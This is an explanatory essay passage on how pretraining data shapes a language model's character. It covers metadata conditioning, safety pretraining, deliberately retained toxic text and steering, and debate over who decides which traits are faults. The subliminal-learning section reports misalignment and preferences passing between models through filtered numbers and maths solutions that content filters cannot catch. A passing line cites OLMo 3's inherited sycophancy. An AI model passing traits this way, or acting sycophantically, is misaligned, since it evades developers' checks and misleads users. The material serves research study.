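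Grading every sentence requires a judgement about what is bad, but a web page's address can serve as a ready-made label. *Metadata Conditioning Accelerates Language Model Pre-training* (2025) put each page's address in front of its text, then finished training without addresses so that the model would also work without them. Starting a prompt with a suitable address, real or invented, changed the model's behaviour. Tests with addresses scrambled into codes suggested that the labels work mainly by grouping pages from the same source.

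This is what the learned-characters view would predict, since a site's address is evidence about who is writing. A developer could in principle use the address of a friendly gardening forum to get the forum's manner without deciding which of its sentences are friendly. But the address also indicates the forum's subject, format and readers, so the model might start writing about gardening too. *URLs Help, Topics Guide* (2025) reports that adding addresses sped up pretraining by 33% in earlier work, but it also cites a finding that such labels help only when the prompt is long enough to show what kind of text is wanted.

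### Rewriting bad text and adding good text

In *Safety Pretraining* (2025), Maini, Goyal and colleagues combined several of these methods in a model with 1.7 billion parameters. They scored web pages for harm from 0 to 5. They used Llama 3.1 8B to rewrite pages that scored 1 to 3 into formats such as podcasts and classroom lessons, adding context and explaining the risks. For example, an archive page about a postcard of a lynching became a conversation in which a child asks about the picture and a parent explains racism. They turned pages that scored 4 or 5 into dialogues in which an assistant politely refuses a harmful request, then turned those dialogues into articles with a moral lesson.

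All the models had the same kind of instruction tuning, including safety examples, and nearly all of them refused harmful requests afterwards. The researchers then fine-tuned them on school mathematics and tested them again. Each row from the third onwards adds something to the row above.

| Pretraining text | Harmful requests the model went along with |
|---|---|
| Unfiltered | 38.8% |
| Only the safest pages (score 0) | 43.8% |
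| Plus rewritten pages | 33.6% |
| Plus refusals | 25.1% |
| Plus moral lessons | 20.0% |
| Plus warning tags | About 8% |

Deletion alone made the model worse. Maini and colleagues think this happened because the model had never learned to deal with unsafe material. That is plausible, but the safest pages are also a smaller and narrower corpus, which may have contributed. Adding refusals reduced harmful compliance a good deal, which is not surprising because they closely resemble the test. This effectively moves post-training into pretraining. The moral lessons are more interesting because they changed what the model did in dialogue even though they were written as articles.

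The researchers labelled harmful pages by inserting a warning tag at random points, so that tags made up 5% of the pages' length. While the finished model writes, a search procedure considers several continuations, checks how likely the tag is to follow each one, and discards the half with the highest likelihood. When the researchers introduced the tags only during fine-tuning, the rate was about 30% instead of 8%.

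The model scored about as well on general tests as one trained on unfiltered text. The paper's introduction mentions a modest increase in refusals of harmless requests, but its test found no increase.

Rewriting also replaced the styles of many human writers with that of one small Llama model, across more than 100 billion tokens, and these scores don't measure that loss. It may be acceptable if the aim is to stop a model from inheriting cruelty. But the rewritten text also loses the anger, grief and black humour of the original pages, and the new model learns how parents talk from Llama's imitation of them.

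Developers can also write new text about the character they want. Stories about well-behaved AIs worked better than deleting text in *Alignment Pretraining* and helped Claude, but OpenAI saw little effect in most tests that differed from the situations in the documents. A developer who wants a generally warmer model would therefore be unwise to rely on a few hundred million tokens about AIs in dilemmas. Warmth might have to appear in text on many subjects, and nobody has shown how much of this text would be enough.

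### Keeping bad text on purpose

Li, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *When Bad Data Leads to Good Models*, argue that training on some toxic text makes a model's toxicity easier to remove later. They trained Olmo-1B models on a fixed amount of C4 plus enough 4chan posts to make up 0% to 25% of the corpus. They trained each version twice, on 20.1 to 25.7 billion tokens.

Their explanation concerns directions in the model's activations. A network represents more concepts than it has dimensions, so some directions have to overlap. If $v_i$ is the direction for concept $i$, with length 1, its entanglement is

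$$\mathcal{E}_i = \max_{j \neq i} |v_i \cdot v_j|.$$

If toxicity has an entanglement of 0.8, pushing the model one unit away from it also pushes the model 0.8 units along some other concept, perhaps slang or medicine. In a toy network with 12 concepts and four dimensions, a concept that was rare in the training data was more entangled than the others, but became less entangled as the researchers added examples of it. In the real models, simple classifiers detected toxicity from the activations about one percentage point more accurately, on average, when the corpus included 4chan.

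The next table compares the model trained on clean text with the one trained on text that was 10% 4chan. Toxicity runs from 0 to 100, and loss measures how badly the model predicts ordinary web text. Lower is better for both.

| Treatment after pretraining | Toxicity, clean | Toxicity, 10% 4chan | Loss, clean | Loss, 10% 4chan |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 41.4 | 49.5 | 2.60 | 2.62 |
| A prompt asking for respect | 32.1 | 29.1 | 2.62 | 2.62 |
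| Supervised fine-tuning | 39.3 | 37.6 | 2.68 | 2.71 |
| Preference optimisation | 38.9 | 27.5 | 2.71 | 2.73 |
| Weak steering | 36.3 | 16.3 | 2.63 | 2.65 |
| Strong steering | 19.8 | 2.6 | 2.88 | 3.23 |

The model trained on 4chan was more toxic than the clean model before treatment but less toxic after every treatment. Strong steering lowered its toxicity score to 2.6 but also raised its perplexity by about 84%, which makes that score less impressive. Weak steering gives a fairer comparison. It lowered the 4chan model's score to 16.3, while medium steering lowered the clean model's score only to 28.3 and did more damage. Those two steered models scored about the same on a second toxicity test. Toxicity after steering rose again once 4chan exceeded 10% of the corpus.

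Li and colleagues also tried automated attacks with 200 harmful prompts. Under strong steering, the attacks succeeded on 46% of prompts with the clean model and 38.5% with the other model. The difference of 15 prompts could be chance.

#### Does this work for other traits?

Li and colleagues leave that question open. *Alignment Pretraining* offers the nearest evidence. Negative stories about AI seemed to help when they appeared throughout the corpus but not when they appeared late in it, so the benefit isn't dependable.

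Toxicity is also probably an unusually favourable case. Posts on 4chan look very different from the text in C4, so the model may partly have learned to recognise the website, much as if someone had labelled the text. Condescension is spread across product reviews, academic papers and helpful answers to beginners, so adding more examples of it might not produce a direction that a developer could cleanly subtract.

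More importantly, keeping bad text helps only if someone later suppresses the trait. Nearly every developer trains against insults. But if the corpus contained extra text with a political slant that raters didn't notice, preference training would not remove the slant, and the model would end up more slanted. The same problem arises with models that anyone can download, because a user can switch off the steering and get the 49.5. The argument also doesn't apply to dangerous knowledge, because the purpose of filtering there is to keep the model from representing the subject well.

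### Traits that pass through harmless-looking text

Filtering, labelling and rewriting all require a person or program to recognise the trait in the text. In *Subliminal Learning* (2025), Cloud, Le and colleagues found that a trait can pass from one model to another through text that shows no sign of it. A fuller version appeared in *Nature* as *Language models transmit behavioural traits through hidden signals in data* (2026).

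Researchers told GPT-4.1 nano that it loved owls and had it continue lists of numbers. They discarded every reply that contained anything except numbers and punctuation, then trained a fresh copy of the model on 10,000 of the remaining replies. When asked for its favourite animal, the new copy named owls more than 60% of the time, compared with 12% before this training. Training on numbers from a model that hadn't been told it loved owls did not have this effect.

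Misalignment was passed on in the same way. The researchers trained GPT-4.1 on insecure code, which made it misaligned, then had it write numbers and removed those with bad associations, such as 666. A copy of the original GPT-4.1 trained on the remaining numbers gave misaligned answers almost 10% of the time, compared with less than 1% for the controls. Training on the misaligned model's correct solutions to school mathematics problems, filtered for any hint of misalignment, produced a rate of about 8%. Putting the owl-loving model's numbers in a prompt, without training on them, did not produce a preference for owls, so the numbers don't contain a message that a model can pick up from the prompt.

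#### Why the starting point matters

Suppose the model that writes the data (the teacher) and the model that learns from it (the student) begin with the same parameters, and training has since moved the teacher by a small step $\Delta_T$. On any input, their outputs now differ by about $J\Delta_T$, where the matrix $J$ describes how the outputs respond to each parameter. If the student takes one gradient step to reduce the squared difference, it moves by

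$$\Delta_S = \alpha\, J^{\top} J\, \Delta_T, \qquad\text{so}\qquad \Delta_S \cdot \Delta_T = \alpha\,\lVert J\Delta_T \rVert^2 \ge 0,$$

with $\alpha > 0$. The student never moves away from the teacher, whatever the input was about. If the teacher's step came from training it to love owls, the student's step will normally make it love owls a little more too. When the student starts from different parameters, it has a different $J$, and the gap between the outputs includes everything else on which the two models differ, so the guarantee disappears.

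Cloud and colleagues prove a more general version of this, but only for one small training step. In their experiments, the trait passed reliably only between models with the same starting point. GPT-4.1 and GPT-4o, which reportedly share a starting point, could pass traits to each other, while GPT-4.1 nano and Qwen2.5-7B mostly could not.

Later work shows that a shared starting point greatly helps a teacher model pass its traits to a student but isn't necessary. Tang, Anand and Paulo (2026), in *Tracing Subliminal Learning Through Pretraining*, trained many small Pythia models on one another's numbers. When teacher and student were the same model, 97% of the students favoured the teacher's animal more than any control did, and the median gain among them was 35.3 percentage points. When the two differed in starting parameters and order of training text, 19% did, with a median gain of 0.8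 points. *Regularization Amplifies Subliminal Learning* (2026) trained Qwen and Llama models on a million number sequences from a cat-loving Qwen. The Qwen students named cats in 57% to 80% of their answers and the Llama student in a few percent. In *Beyond Owls* (2026), skill at counting letters passed between copies of one model but not to a model from another family.

Researchers disagree about how robust the effect is. Nief, Fu and colleagues (2026), in *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact*, found that it vanished when they trained all of a model's parameters instead of a small added set. Tang and colleagues did find the effect when training all parameters, though in a much smaller model. Nief and colleagues also found that the effect depended on the prompt. One Qwen model's preference for wolves was barely a disposition, because it depended so heavily on a one-sentence system prompt.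 The model named wolves 50% of the time with the system prompt used in training and 13% with no system prompt, compared with about 9% before training.

*Subliminal Learning Is Steering Vector Distillation* (2026) connects the effect to persona vectors. It argues that training on the teacher's numbers recreates a steering vector inside the student. It also finds that if steering can't make a model favour an animal, such as the raccoon, training on numbers doesn't transmit that preference either. The effect can also occur without a teacher. In *Instilling Behavior by Not Training on Specific Random Numbers*, Long and Paulo (2026) changed a model's favourite animal by training it on random numbers and skipping selected ones. The numbers to skip varied between models, so no list of forbidden numbers could prevent this.

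#### What this means for web text

None of this applies to text that people wrote. A person and a network share no starting parameters, so human temperament can reach a model only through the content and wording of the text.

Web pages written by chatbots could pass hidden traits to models trained on them, but the conditions for this are poor. A new base model starts from random parameters, so it doesn't share a starting point even with its own developer's previous chatbot. The text comes from many models, and people edit some of the pages. Tang and colleagues found that Pythia models acquired preferences from numbers only weakly until late in pretraining. Students that learned from the teacher's full probabilities, instead of its text, acquired its traits about as well from a different starting point as from the same one, but web pages don't include those probabilities.

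The risk is much greater when a developer uses one version of a model to write fine-tuning data for another, which is common. Traits also seem to pass between model families more easily through ordinary prose than through numbers, according to work cited in *Regularization Amplifies Subliminal Learning*. OLMo 3's sycophancy may be an example, since it came from preference pairs that showed almost none, some of them written by Qwen models. A developer using such data needs to know which model wrote it as well as what it contains.

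### Who should decide which traits are faults?

All of these methods require a decision about what counts as bad, and that decision is often built into a classifier. Longpre and colleagues acknowledge that Perspective reflects the values of the people who rated its training comments. Maini and colleagues took their harm labels from OpenAI's models. People disagree far more about bluntness, piety, sarcasm or deference to elders than about threats and slurs, and the same trait may be considered rude in one society and honest in another.

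Some people think developers should choose what models inherit, because they understand the system and the law can hold them responsible for it. The usual objection is that a few hundred people with similar backgrounds would be deciding how a product used all over the world behaves. Governments or public assemblies would have a better claim to speak for everyone. But a government can use control over text for its own ends, as China's does through state media, and a majority may well regard a minority's dialect as a fault.

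The results of Xu and colleagues support giving people a say in how their own writing is judged. Speakers of African American English are better placed than other annotators to tell abuse from ordinary talk in that dialect. But they won't always agree, and somebody still has to decide whose judgement counts when a page insults one group in the dialect of another.

Language checks and quality filters remove most of the web before anyone thinks about character, so leaving the corpus alone, as some would prefer, isn't really an option. Others would leave the choice to users, which is more practical with labels than with deletion. Labels let different people ask for different things, while deletion makes the choice for everyone who later builds on the model. That is a good reason to prefer labels for traits that people reasonably disagree about, and to reserve deletion for things like weapons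 knowledge, where one user's choice endangers others.

Outsiders currently have little information about how training data is filtered. Maini and colleagues propose that developers publish a report card with each dataset, showing how its pages score for harm and how often different kinds of harmful phrases occur. A similar card could list what the filters removed, with samples, so that the people who wrote those pages could object.
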